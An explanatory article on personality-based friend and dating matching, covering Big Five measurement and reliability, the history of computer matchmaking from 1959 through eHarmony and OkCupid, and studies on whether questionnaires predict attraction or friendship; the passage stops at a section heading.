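# Personality-based friend matching and the inference of personality from online behaviour

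## What personality scores and recommender systems are

Personality-based friend matching means suggesting friends, dates or other contacts to people by comparing their personalities. The matching service needs a personality score for each user. It can get the score from a self-report questionnaire, in which users rate statements about themselves. It can also estimate the score from a user's digital footprint, the record of likes, posts, app use and chat logs they leave online.

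Timeleft, a company that seats strangers together for dinner, matches them using a questionnaire. New users take a personality test and state their language, budget and preferred type of event. The company's software then finds five other people for the table. According to the company, users learn the venue 24 hours ahead and the table number one hour ahead. Timeleft lists personality compatibility first among the factors it considers, and it does not consider profession, nationality or relationship status. Its test is closer to a survey of values than to the tests psychologists use. For example, it covers how much family, spirituality, challenge and humour matter to the person (Timeleft, 2025).

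*Americans are paying $290 to meet strangers as friendship apps spread* (Herbst, 2026) reports that Timeleft operates in more than 200 cities and that it and two rivals, 222 and Real Roots, each bring in millions of dollars a year. Some users of these apps have complained on social media that they did not click with their group. Timeleft promises little about how well group members will get along and warns that outcomes vary.

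### Where the Big Five came from

Most research on personality matching uses the Big Five, a model that scores a person on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model began with the words for personality found in dictionaries. Saucier and Goldberg's *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* sets out its founding assumption, that the most important differences between people tend to become single words in the language.

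In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert found 17,953 English words for human traits in an unabridged Webster's dictionary. Johnson (2023), in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*, describes how they proposed to shorten the list by keeping words for stable tendencies, such as "sociable", and removing words for passing states ("frantic"), value judgements ("worthy") and matters barely related to personality ("lean"). About 4,500 words remained.

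That is still far too many to ask anyone about, and many of them overlap. Factor analysis is a way to handle the overlap. Researchers have many people rate themselves or their acquaintances on each word, then calculate the correlation between every pair of words. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Ratings for "talkative" go together much more closely with ratings for "outgoing" than with ratings for "thorough". The researchers then look for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would approximately reproduce all the correlations. Each rating is treated as a weighted sum of the person's positions on the factors, plus a remainder specific to that word. Researchers can then name each factor based on the words with the heaviest weights on it.

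Louis Thurstone had tried this on 60 adjectives by 1934. In 1943 Raymond Cattell reduced the Allport and Odbert list to 35 variables, each with two opposite poles, according to Lewis Goldberg's 1993 review, *The structure of phenotypic personality traits*. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found the same five factors in several sets of ratings. Goldberg later coined the name "Big Five", according to *Lewis R. Goldberg*, a profile by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

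The five factors summarise how people describe one another, and are not separately discovered mechanisms in the mind. The number of factors is debatable. Saucier and Goldberg compared studies in English and 12 other languages and found that the Big Five appeared more clearly in some languages than in others. A rival model, HEXACO, adds a sixth dimension for honesty and humility.

### What the scores mean and how questionnaires produce them

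Each trait is a scale on which most people sit near the middle. The table shows the two ends of each scale. Its adjectives come from the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), introduced in *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains* (Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann, 2003). Its statements come from the BFI-10, a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory (BFI).

| Trait | High score | Low score | BFI-10 statements (high end; low end) |
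|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Open to new experiences, complex | Conventional, uncreative | "I have an active imagination"; "I have few artistic interests" |
| Conscientiousness | Dependable, self-disciplined | Disorganized, careless | "I do a thorough job"; "I tend to be lazy" |
| Extraversion | Extraverted, enthusiastic | Reserved, quiet | "I am outgoing, sociable"; "I am reserved" |
| Agreeableness | Sympathetic, warm | Critical, quarrelsome | "I am generally trusting"; "I tend to find fault with others" |
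| Neuroticism | Anxious, easily upset | Calm, emotionally stable | "I get nervous easily"; "I am relaxed, handle stress well" |

Suppose someone answers the BFI-10 on its scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and gives 4 to "I am outgoing, sociable" and 2 to "I am reserved". Agreeing with the second statement indicates low extraversion, so the scorer reverses that answer (6 minus 2 makes 4) and averages the two. The person's extraversion score is 4, which is meaningful only in comparison with other people's scores.

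Longer questionnaires have more items on each trait. The BFI has 44 items and takes about five minutes. The NEO-PI-R has 240, takes about 45 minutes, and also scores six narrower facets within each trait. The TIPI takes about a minute, which is why designers of recommender systems like it. *A Survey on Personality-Aware Recommendation Systems* (Dhelim, Aung and colleagues, 2021) lists 38 works that used a questionnaire, 17 of which used one with ten items or fewer.

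### What a correlation means in practice

Correlations turn up everywhere in this field, as measures of how well one test agrees with another, or how well a computer's estimate agrees with a questionnaire. An r of 0.4 sounds like 40% of something, and it isn't. A more useful reading is to take two people at random and ask how often the estimate puts them in the right order, say by correctly picking the more extraverted of the two. If both sets of scores are jointly normal (bell-shaped, and related in a straight line), the answer is

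1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, take the difference between the two people on the estimate and the difference between them on the trait. The order is right when both differences have the same sign. Two normal variables with correlation r behave like projections of one random arrow onto two lines set at an angle of arccos(r). The arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, and the share of directions in which both projections have the same sign works out to the formula above.

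| r | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.56 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 1 | 100% |

Random guessing puts half of all pairs of people in the right order, and a correlation of r = 0.3 adds ten correct orderings per hundred pairs. That improvement can be valuable to an advertiser with a million recipients, but it is little help to one person choosing between two strangers.

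Gosling and colleagues provide a human benchmark. They had students who had never met talk in pairs for 15 minutes and then rate each other on the BFI. These ratings correlated 0.35 on average with the students' self-ratings from some weeks earlier, and 0.46 for extraversion. By the formula, ratings made after such a conversation would put two people in the same order as their self-ratings about 61% of the time, and about 65% for extraversion. The sample was only 59 people, so the figures are rough.

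### Why short forms are less reliable

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same score when someone repeats it. Any single answer reflects both the trait and chance influences, such as the person's mood that day, an odd reading of a word or a slip of the finger. These influences tend to cancel out over many items, but often not over only two.

Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, tends to rise as a scale gets longer. In its standardised form, alpha equals kc / (1 + (k - 1)c) for k items whose average correlation with one another is c. If c is 0.3, alpha is 0.46 for two items and 0.77 for eight, though the eight are no better individually. The TIPI's alphas ranged from 0.40 for agreeableness to 0.73 for emotional stability (neuroticism reversed). For the BFI-10, *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* cites an alpha of 0.44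 from a 2023 validation study of 60,000 people.

Gosling and colleagues argue, reasonably, that alpha is unfair to their test, because they deliberately chose two items per trait that measure different aspects of it, which lowers the correlation between them. Retesting is a better check. When 180 students took the TIPI again after six weeks, their scores correlated 0.72 on average with the first round. The 44-item BFI had a retest correlation of 0.80, but with different students and after only two weeks, so the real gap may be smaller. The TIPI also agreed with the BFI about as well as other long questionnaires did, with a mean r of 0.77, though the correlation for openness was lower, at 0.65.

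This is good enough for averages over thousands of people but imprecise for one person. If we treat 0.72 as the test's reliability, someone who scores exactly average could, with 95% confidence, stand anywhere from about the 15th to the 85th percentile on the trait. Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues (2014), in *Big Five Inventory (BFI-10)*, likewise describe their short form as "a rough measurement" of an individual. Gosling and colleagues recommended the TIPI for cases where time is short, where researchers can tolerate weaker measurement, or where personality is not the main topic, but personality is the main topic in a personality matcher.

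Researchers usually check inferred traits, the scores that software estimates from a digital footprint, against a questionnaire, so noise in the questionnaire also limits what they can learn about those traits. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, for instance, used an Italian TIPI whose alphas ran from 0.32 to 0.70. Even a perfect estimate of a trait could correlate only about 0.85 (the square root of 0.72) with a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.72.

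Adding items to a questionnaire does not remove every source of error. People judge themselves against those around them, which psychologists call the reference-group effect. Dhelim and colleagues' survey gives the example of an introverted engineer who works among even more introverted engineers and so reports being an extravert. A matching service that paired this engineer with an extraverted salesperson would be relying on similar scores for two people with quite different personalities. The survey also concludes that the temptation to give flattering answers does not affect recommender systems, because users gain nothing by misleading them. That is plausible for films but much less so for dating, where a user may well want to look calm and kind.

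### Sixteen types or five scores

Many friendship and dating apps use the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, or a similar test, instead of the Big Five. This test sorts people by four either-or choices: extraversion (E) or introversion (I), intuition (N) or sensing (S), feeling (F) or thinking (T), and perceiving (P) or judging (J). The four letters form one of 16 types, such as INFP. Ur My Type connects people by type in about 30 seconds. Pdb offers Myers-Briggs types alongside the Big Five and the Enneagram, another typology. A four-letter type is easy to remember and fits on a profile, which probably explains much of its appeal.

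Researchers mostly prefer scores to personality types. Dhelim, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Big-Five, MPTI, Eysenck or HEXACO*, note that work on personality and computing rarely uses Myers-Briggs. The psychologist Poston, in *The Personality Test Industrial Complex*, points to decades of research challenging its quality as a measure. The basic problem is that Myers-Briggs divides people at the middle of each scale. Two people on either side of the line between introvert and extravert get opposite letters even if they are nearly alike, while a mild introvert and an extreme one get the same letter.

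Splitting each scale in two also magnifies error. Suppose, generously, that each of the four scales had a retest correlation of 0.80, as the BFI does, and was split at the average. The formula for ordering pairs then gives a person an 80% chance of landing on the same side of a scale twice. If the four scales are independent, the chance of keeping all four letters is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 40%. This is an illustration, not a measurement of the Myers-Briggs test, but it shows how fairly reliable scores can produce an unstable type. The four scales also have no counterpart to neuroticism.

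### How recommender systems choose

A recommender system is software that searches a large stock of items for the few that a particular user is likely to want. Content-based filtering compares the items themselves, so someone who liked three submarine films is recommended a fourth. Collaborative filtering finds other users with similar past ratings, called neighbours, and recommends what they rated highly, regardless of what the films are about. Hybrid systems combine the two methods.

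Collaborative filtering has no data to work from when a new user has rated nothing. This is called the cold-start problem, and it is the main technical reason for using personality in recommender systems. A ten-item test at registration lets the system find users with similar personalities before the new user has rated anything. Dhelim, Chen and colleagues describe a weighted formula that combines similarity of personality with similarity of ratings, which are included once the user begins to supply them. The cold-start problem can also affect a whole city. Timeleft uses more data to fine-tune its groups in large, established cities, while in newer ones it relaxes the matching constraints and aims for as many new encounters as possible.

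Recommending people is harder than recommending films because both people have to want the match, a task researchers call reciprocal recommendation. Suppose Anna would want to meet Ben with probability 0.5, and Ben would want to meet Anna with probability 0.2. If the two are independent, the introduction suits both of them only one time in ten, however well the system predicts Anna's taste. A good system has to estimate both probabilities and rank candidates by some combination of them. It also has to avoid putting the same popular people at the top of everyone's list, because they will ignore most of the requests they receive. Newcomers create a double cold start problem, since the system knows neither whom they like nor who likes them.

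Services ask for consent at different points. On Bumble BFF, a friend-finding app, two users have to match with each other before the app connects them. Timeleft assigns people to a table first and lets them decide afterwards whether to stay in touch. This avoids the awkward moment of refusal, but both people in a pair still have to want to stay in touch, and a table of six contains 15 pairs.

### What personality matching assumes

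Any service that introduces people because of their personality scores assumes that the scores are accurate enough for decisions about individuals. It also assumes that the chosen pattern of scores, whether similar or complementary, makes people get on.

Ordinary recommender systems also look for people with similar personalities, but they do so to predict taste. If people who resemble Anna enjoy a certain novel, Anna may enjoy it too, whether or not she would enjoy their company. A friend matcher needs the stronger assumption that she would, which is easy to overlook because both kinds of system look for similar people. Services also differ in which pattern they look for. Timeleft mixes introverts and extroverts at its tables for what it calls "a balanced rhythm", whereas a system that matched people with similar personalities would tend to seat the introverts together.

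If similarity helps only a little, noisy scores reduce that benefit further, because some pairs with similar scores are not alike. A company that collects ratings after each meeting can at least check how well its matches work. Timeleft asks diners how compatible they felt with each of the others, and Herbst reports that 222 trains its matching models on such feedback. These ratings measure how an evening went, though, and friendships take longer to form.

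## Matching strangers by questionnaire, from 1959 to the tests of 2020

Computer matchmaking began in 1959 as coursework for a Stanford mathematics class, whose students programmed an IBM 650 computer to pair 49 men with 49 women for a party. According to *Online Dating* (Finkel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2012), everyone filled in a questionnaire on topics including age, height, religion, personality and hobbies. The program calculated a difference score for every possible couple, paired the man and woman with the lowest score, and repeated this with whoever was left.

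Matching the closest pair first can leave later pairs poorly matched. Suppose Al differs from Xena by 1 point and from Yvonne by 2, while Bob differs from Xena by 2 and from Yvonne by 9. The Stanford method pairs Al with Xena, which leaves Bob and Yvonne 9 points apart. Pairing Al with Yvonne and Bob with Xena would put both couples 2 points apart. The students' last pairs did include some "odd couples". The project also led to one marriage, and the students received an A for the course.

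In Britain, Joan Ball started the first commercial computer matchmaking company, the St. James Computer Dating Service, which ran its first matches in 1964. Harvard students launched Operation Match the next year. For $3, a student could fill in a questionnaire and receive a list of compatible people. The company had received about 90,000 questionnaires by the autumn of 1965, but struggled to process them on its rented computer. It closed in 1968.

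Operation Match asked students to rate both themselves and their ideal mate on characteristics such as intelligence and attractiveness. The Stanford program had looked for people who were alike, but this questionnaire also recorded what each person wanted. Later dating sites used both similarity and stated preferences.

### eHarmony and its rivals

The first big dating websites, such as Match.com (1995), were searchable collections of personal advertisements. eHarmony, which launched in 2000, chose matches for its users and said it did so scientifically. Its founder, the clinical psychologist Neil Clark Warren, developed the system with a team that included the psychologist Galen Buckwalter. They drew on Warren's interviews with married people and a review of research on lasting relationships.

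By the time of the 2012 review, eHarmony was scoring people on 29 dimensions, using a questionnaire of about 300 items. The company divided the dimensions into "core traits", such as curiosity and dominance, which it considered fairly fixed in adulthood, and "vital attributes", such as spirituality and ways of handling conflict, which experience could change. It matched people mainly by similarity. Warren's slogan was that "opposites attract, but then they attack", and he argued that every difference between two partners takes effort to manage.

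Buckwalter and a colleague described the method a little more precisely in 2009. The system favoured couples in which both people scored high on traits linked to good marriages, and it minimised differences on traits where similarity seemed to help. These are separate aims. Two calm people may do well together because each would be easy for anyone to live with.

eHarmony patented its system but did not publish the formula it used. Its chief scientist, Gian Gonzaga, said that outside inspection would reveal the "secret sauce" to competitors. Finkel and colleagues could find no public account of which items made up each dimension, or of how reliable and valid the scores were. By 2010 the company was also using behaviour on the site, such as how long people took to answer messages.

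eHarmony also turned away some paying customers. According to press reports and interviews with Warren, it rejected applicants who had married too many times, whose answers suggested depression or other emotional problems, or who seemed to be answering misleadingly. Warren said it also rejected people who were unusually intelligent or educated, because they were hard to match. As the reviewers noted, this excluded many of the people who most needed a matchmaker. In its first years, eHarmony also did not match people of the same sex. It faced a lawsuit over this in California in 2007 and agreed in 2008 to provide a gay dating service.

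Its rivals used quite different theories, as this summary from the 2012 review shows.

| Site | What it measured | Whom it paired |
|---|---|---|
| eHarmony (2000) | 29 dimensions of personality, values and background | People who were similar |
| PerfectMatch (2002) | Eight characteristics, loosely based on Myers-Briggs | People similar on four; similar or different on the other four |
| Chemistry.com (2005) | Four types, which its designer linked to hormones and brain chemicals | Explorers with Explorers, Builders with Builders, Directors with Negotiators |

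The anthropologist Helen Fisher designed Chemistry.com's test. It had about 60 items, including one on the relative lengths of the index and ring fingers, which Fisher regarded as a sign of testosterone level. Chemistry.com promised less than eHarmony. It offered help with the first steps and told users that only they could know who was right for them.

eHarmony looked for couples who were similar in dominance, while PerfectMatch's adviser, the sociologist Pepper Schwartz, held that a dominant person does better with someone willing to compromise. Either at least one of them was wrong, or dominance made too little difference for either company to notice.

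### OkCupid's formula, worked through

OkCupid, which launched in 2004, published its formula. Users answered multiple-choice questions, marked which answers they would accept from a match, and rated how much each question mattered. Rudder, one of the site's founders, gave the weights in a talk, *Inside OKCupid*: 0 for irrelevant, 1 for a little important, 10 for somewhat important, 50 for very important and 250 for mandatory.

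Suppose Anna and Ben have both answered three questions.

| Question | Anna's answer | Ben's answer | Anna accepts (weight) | Ben accepts (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want children? | Yes | Yes | Yes (50) | Yes (10) |
| Is your home tidy? | Always | Sometimes | Always (10) | Always or sometimes (1) |
| Do you like horror films? | They're all right | Love them | Love them or all right (1) | Love them (10) |

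Anna's weights add up to 61. Ben gives acceptable answers about children and films, so he earns 51 of the 61 points, or 84%. Ben's weights add up to 21, and Anna earns 11 of them, or 52%. The site multiplied the two percentages and took the square root, which gives 66%.

This is the geometric mean, which scores one-sided matches lower than an ordinary average does. If Anna satisfied Ben completely and Ben did not satisfy Anna at all, the ordinary average would be 50%, but the geometric mean would be zero. That suits a service in which both people have to agree to meet.

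A transcript of the talk on Amara, a subtitling site, bases the root on the number of questions, which was two in Rudder's example, but it should depend on the number of people. If the site took a hundredth root for a hundred questions, two people who each satisfied the other only half the time would be a 99% match. The blog Putanumonit (2016) gives the square root for any number of questions, then subtracts 1 divided by the number of questions answered. With three questions, Anna and Ben lose 33 percentage points and end up at 33%. With the same satisfaction scores after a hundred questions, they would lose one point and get 65%.

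The weights strongly affect the score. If Ben had said no to children, he would have earned 1 of Anna's 61 points, and his score would have dropped from 84% to 2%. The score therefore depends mostly on the few things a person has called very important. The formula contains no theory of personality, and it relies on people knowing what they want. Two people can score highly without being alike, as long as each gives the answers the other wants.

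### The computer dance and Project Cupid

Psychologists had already tested computer dating in the 1960s. Elaine Walster and three colleagues invited new students at the University of Minnesota to a dance and told them that a computer would choose their dates. The researchers actually paired 376 men and 376 women at random, except that they never gave a man a taller partner. They had personality and ability scores for the students, and student helpers had discreetly rated everyone's looks. During the dance, the students reported how much they liked their dates.

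Walster's team reported in *Importance of Physical Attractiveness in Dating Behavior* (1966) that good looks made a date more popular, while personality and intelligence scores did not predict liking. Participants generally preferred the more attractive dates, although the researchers had expected them to prefer dates about as attractive as themselves. Because the pairing was random, this is strong evidence about first impressions, but one evening is a poor guide to who would have made a good couple.

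Walster (later Hatfield) soon had a chance to build a real matchmaking service. In 1969 a wealthy university trustee, whose daughter had failed to find suitable dates, set out to fund a non-profit one, and later offered $100,000. Walster and two other psychologists, George Levinger and Zick Rubin, reviewed the available questionnaires for "Project Cupid". Levinger wrote that the group was not ready to promise clients better matches than they could find on their own. After two more meetings, with outside experts, the psychologists ended the project.

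### The 2012 review of the sites' claims

Finkel and colleagues examined whether the commercial sites had since produced the evidence that Project Cupid lacked. They found no randomised experiment on any dating site or its matching procedure, and no published report detailed enough for other researchers to repeat the work.

eHarmony did have figures to cite. It said that 542 people a day married in the United States because of the site, nearly 5% of new marriages. But a site that introduces very large numbers of single people will produce marriages even if it pairs them at random. The company's researchers had also reported that couples who met through eHarmony were better adjusted than couples who met in other ways. The reviewers objected that people who pay for such a site, and pass its screening, may be keener on a relationship and better at keeping one. Users who trust the formula may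 also give their matches more of a chance.

To rule out these explanations, the review proposed an experiment that would compare eHarmony's usual matches with three control groups:

- People who had to wait until the study was over before they could join. This would deal with differences between those who sign up and those who don't.
- People who received random matches but believed that the formula had chosen them, as a placebo.
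- People whom the site had screened for general suitability but had not matched for compatibility.

The last group matters because eHarmony rejected some applicants. If it turned away people likely to have unhappy relationships, its couples could be happier than average even if its pairing rule had no effect. The same experiment could also test the language-model matchmakers that have appeared since 2023.

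The review also argued that no questionnaire completed before two people meet could predict much about their future together. Relationships depend partly on how the couple talk and handle conflict, which nobody can observe until they have met. They also depend on later events, such as illness or unemployment. Stable traits do matter, but even neuroticism, the personality trait with the largest effect, generally explained less than 5% of the variance in later satisfaction. (Variance is a measure of how much people's scores differ. A predictor that explains 5% of it has a correlation of about 0.22 with the outcome.)

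Some studies had reported predicting divorce with more than 80% or even 90% accuracy. The review gave two reasons to doubt that this would help a matchmaker. First, the researchers had fitted their formulas to couples whose outcomes they already knew. When other researchers tested a formula on the half of the sample they had not used to build it, its ability to account for divorce fell from 65% to 21%. Second, high accuracy is easy to achieve when the outcome is rare. If 7 couples in 100 divorce in a year, someone who predicts that nobody will divorce is right 93% of the time without identifying any of the couples who do.

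*Dating in the Digital Age*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, said the algorithms were unlikely to work "even in principle". That claim is stronger than the reviewers' evidence on the formulas themselves, which they could not inspect. They make a good case against large effects, but everything they cited is compatible with a small benefit from matching and with a benefit from screening.

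### OkCupid's false match percentages

In July 2014 Rudder revealed on OkCupid's blog that the company had run something close to the placebo test on users without their knowledge. It told pairs whose true match was about 30% that their match was 90%. These users became more likely to send a first message, and those who did were more likely to go on to exchange at least four messages, which the company counted as a real conversation. Rudder concluded that people who think they are a good match act as if they are.

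The true percentage also seemed to matter, since conversations were most common when the formula gave a high score and the site displayed it. But the experiment shows that part of the formula's apparent success came from users' belief in it. A company that counts messages between its recommended pairs would credit that part to its algorithm. OkCupid also measured only messages, and people can exchange four messages without wanting to meet.

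Many users objected to the deception. Rudder replied that every website experiments on its users, and OkCupid told the people involved their correct percentages afterwards.

### Separating compatibility from popularity

When Anna likes Ben, it may be because she likes most people or because most people like Ben. Neither makes them compatible in the sense a matchmaker needs. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel separated these influences using two sets of speed dates, with 163 students in 2005 and 187 in 2007. Each student had four-minute dates with about 12 people of the opposite sex. After each date, both people answered three questions about their desire for the other, and the average gave a score from 1 to 9.

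Because everyone rated and was rated by many people, the researchers could split each rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect

The actor effect is how far a person's ratings of others are above or below the overall average, so a choosy person has a low one. The partner effect is how far the ratings a person receives are above or below that average, so a desirable person has a high one. The relationship effect is whatever remains, the only one of the three that measures compatibility.

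Suppose the overall average rating is 5. Anna gives her dates 4 on average, so her actor effect is -1. Ben's dates give him 6 on average, so his partner effect is +1. From these alone we would expect Anna to give Ben a 5. If she gives him an 8, the extra 3 points are her particular liking for him. Ben's particular liking for Anna is calculated separately and may be very different.

The relationship effect was the largest, accounting for 31% to 36% of the variance in desire, compared with 23% to 26% for partner effects and 12% to 14% for actor effects. The rest was measurement error. A good questionnaire therefore had plenty of compatibility to predict.

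One to two weeks before the dates, the students completed a 30-minute questionnaire. It produced 182 measures in the first sample and 112 in the second, including the Big Five, values, self-rated attractiveness and what each person wanted in a partner. The researchers analysed these with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the data, and the researchers check its predictions on the rest. The method can find combinations that the researchers did not specify in advance, for example that extraverted partners appeal mainly to people with low self-esteem.

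| What the questionnaires predicted | Variance explained within each sample | Correlation when a model from the first sample predicted the second |
|---|---|---|
| How much a person desires others (actor) | 5% to 18% | 0.19 |
| How much others desire a person (partner) | 18% to 27% | 0.26 |
| A man's particular desire for a woman | -5% to 0% | -0.06 |
| A woman's particular desire for a man | -3% to 1% | 0.02 |

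A negative percentage means the model did worse than guessing the average for every couple. The last column is the stricter test, because no data from the second group of students went into building the model. If the scores are roughly normal, a model with a correlation of 0.26 ranks two people in the right order of desirability about 58% of the time. For women's particular desire, even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 0.08, would give only 53%.

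To check whether the method was at fault, Joel and colleagues tested it on simulated data containing interactions between one person's preferences and the other's traits, and it detected them. When they also gave it the students' impressions from just after each date, it explained 16% to 29% of the variance in particular desire, and the best predictor was a feeling of chemistry. This shows that the relationship effect was more than noise, but a matchmaker can't use those impressions because the match has to be made before the date.

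The result is strong evidence against the claim that a questionnaire can predict which two students will click, but weaker evidence about dating in general. The students were nearly all about the same age, so the study could not measure the benefit of pairing people of similar ages. They also met for only four minutes, and a couple who felt no initial attraction might still have suited each other in the long run. The researchers noted, too, that compatibility might come from many tiny effects, which would take many thousands of people to detect.

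### Couples who had already formed

Three years later, Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020) studied long-term relationships in a much larger project. In *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*, they combined 43 datasets covering 11,196 couples. The studies had followed couples for 14 months on average. They again used random forests, this time to predict how satisfied people were with their relationship.

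| Information used | Variance in satisfaction explained at the start |
|---|---|
| The person's own traits and circumstances | 19% |
| The partner's traits and circumstances | 5% |
| Both people's traits and circumstances | 21% |
| The person's own view of the relationship | 45% |
| Everything above, plus the partner's view of the relationship | 44% |

The third row is the most relevant to matching. If similar people, or certain opposites, were much happier together, a model using both people's traits should have predicted satisfaction far better than one using only one person's. It explained only two percentage points more of the variance. A partner's traits alone explained 5%, which would rank two people correctly by satisfaction about 57% of the time.

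The most consistent predictors of satisfaction were mostly signs of general wellbeing or of how a person approaches closeness, such as life satisfaction, depression and anxiety about relationships. The Big Five traits were less consistent predictors. The models kept measures of agreeableness 54% of the time, neuroticism 41% and extraversion 28%. These figures show how often a measure was useful, not how large its effect was.

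People's views of their own relationship predicted satisfaction best, especially whether they thought their partner was committed and how much they appreciated the partner. This is partly because someone who is happy with a relationship tends to describe all of it favourably. No set of measures explained more than 5% of the variance in how satisfaction changed over time.

This did not test matchmaking, because every couple had already chosen each other. The data left out pairs who met and disliked each other, or who never met. If very different people rarely become couples, data on couples will also contain little evidence of how badly they would get on. The 2017 study avoided this problem because the researchers decided who met whom, but it covered only the first four minutes. Measuring people before they meet and then following them into established relationships would avoid both problems,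 but in 2017 Joel and colleagues knew of no study that had done so.

The closest later attempt covers the period between a first meeting and a settled relationship. In *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development*, Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2021) followed 208 single people for seven months as they reported on 1,065 potential partners. The researchers found only modest support for the idea that particular kinds of people are drawn to particular kinds of partner. People were also no more interested in partners who matched the ideals they had described, which weakens the case for a formula like OkCupid's. All of these studies concern romance, and friends may choose each other differently.

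## Whether friends have similar personalities

The similarity-attraction hypothesis is that the more similar two people are, the more they will like each other. The social psychologist Theodore Newcomb tested it at the University of Michigan in the 1950s by giving free rooms in a shared house to male students who had never met. Over the term, men whose attitudes had matched before they arrived tended to become friends.

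Donn Byrne studied the question in the laboratory. Participants stated their attitudes on various topics, then read a questionnaire they thought a stranger had completed. Byrne had made up the stranger's answers to agree with the participant's on a chosen share of the topics. Liking for the stranger rose linearly with that share. Other researchers ran many versions of this experiment, and *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) pooled 240 laboratory studies. In a more recent version, *Playing with Strangers* (Launay and Dunbar, 2015) introduced people online to virtual partners. Liking again rose steadily with the number of things the two had in common, and shared musical taste, religion and ethical views had the most consistent effects.

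A matcher that uses the Big Five, however, needs the effect to hold for personality traits, not just attitudes and tastes. Psychologists have given several reasons why it might. Byrne argued that agreement is rewarding because it confirms a person's own views, and that the good feeling carries over to the person who agreed. Another reason is that similar people are easier to predict, so talking to them takes less effort. For example, two quiet people may both be comfortable with a pause that would bother a talkative person.

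A third argument, from game theory, applies to agreeableness. Two generous people who cooperate both do well, while a generous person with a selfish partner loses out. This explains why agreeable people would seek each other's company, but not why disagreeable people would, because in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game of this kind, a selfish player does best with a generous partner.

### Actual and perceived similarity

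Two friends have high actual similarity if they describe themselves in similar ways, and high perceived similarity if they think they are alike. *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008) combined 460 results from 313 laboratory and field studies. Attraction correlated 0.47 with actual similarity and 0.39 with perceived similarity. The effect of actual similarity was largest when participants never met the other person. In existing relationships, only perceived similarity significantly predicted attraction.

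One reason is that Byrne's participants knew nothing about the stranger except a list of opinions, whereas people who have had a conversation know much more about each other. Studies of existing friends, like those of couples, also leave out the pairs who never got on. And perceived similarity may be partly a result of liking someone.

The similarity between friends is at least partly real. In *Idiosyncratic versus social consensus approaches to personality*, Van Zalk and Denissen followed three groups of people over time and asked their peers how alike each pair seemed. Pairs who seemed alike in extraversion and agreeableness were more likely to become friends, apparently because they also saw themselves as alike.

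### Dutch students who had just met

In *Emerging Late Adolescent Friendship Networks and Big Five Personality Traits*, Selfhout, Burk and colleagues (2010) followed new students from their second week at university. Utrecht University had randomly assigned 489 psychology students to 20 groups, which had compulsory classes together for four to eight hours a week. Chance therefore decided who met whom in these groups, whereas most people meet their friends through a school, job or neighbourhood that already brings similar people together. The researchers chose the ten groups with the best response, and 205 students, 82% of them women, were still taking part at the last of five monthly questionnaires.

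Each month the students rated themselves on a version of the TIPI with a single seven-point scale for each trait. They also rated their relationship with every other member of their group, from 1 (far acquaintance) to 6 (best friend), and the researchers counted 4 or more as friendship. The average student had 1.7 friends in the group in the first month and 3.6 by the third, after which the number levelled off.

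Simply comparing friends' scores would have mixed several processes together. Agreeable people may have agreeable friends merely because everyone likes agreeable people. John and Mark may be alike because Sue chose them both and then introduced them. The researchers used a program called SIENA to estimate these influences together. It treats the change from one month to the next as a series of small steps, in each of which one student can add a friend, drop one or do nothing. Each option has a score:

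f = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + ...

Each s measures a feature of the student's friendships, such as how many are mutual or how similar the friends are, and each β is a weight that the program estimates from the data. If one option scores d more than another, the odds of choosing it over the other are exp(d).

| Trait | Choosing more friends | Being chosen more often | Choosing similar friends |
|---|---|---|---|
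| Agreeableness | No clear effect | 0.14 | 1.55 |
| Extraversion | 0.10 | No clear effect | 1.46 |
| Openness | No clear effect | No clear effect | 1.45 |
| Conscientiousness | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Neuroticism | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

For conscientiousness and neuroticism, the similarity weights were within 0.2 of zero, and their standard errors were about as large as the weights themselves. Similarity in agreeableness had a significant effect in all ten groups, extraversion in eight and openness in seven. The researchers had predicted the results for agreeableness and extraversion, but not for openness.

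Selfhout and colleagues concluded that similarity mattered more than the traits themselves, but the raw weights exaggerate the difference. SIENA's usual measure of similarity runs from 0, for people at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, for people with the same score. The weight of 1.55 for similarity in agreeableness therefore covers all six steps of a seven-point scale, or about 0.26 per step. The weight of 0.14 for being chosen is the effect of a single step. On this reading, similarity had about twice the effect, rather than the eleven times found by comparing the raw weights.

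The same conversion allows a comparison with having friends in common. In the model, having at least one friend in common has a weight of 0.52, and each friend in common adds a further 0.14.

| Difference between two possible friends | Odds of choosing the one with the advantage |
|---|---|
| Same agreeableness score, instead of an average gap | 1.4 times |
| Same score on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, instead of average gaps | 3.0 times |
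| Same sex | 1.5 times |
| One friend in common, instead of none | 1.9 times |
| Three friends in common, instead of none | 2.6 times |
| Already considers the student a friend | 5.6 times |

These figures are approximate. They are based on the assumption that scores are normally distributed and span the whole scale, and they leave out the further connections that each new friend brings. One mutual friend had a larger effect on friendship than an exact match on any single trait. A match on all three traits had a larger effect still, but only about one random pair in a hundred would match on all three, whereas mutual friends are common in a class of 20.

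### Studies that found less

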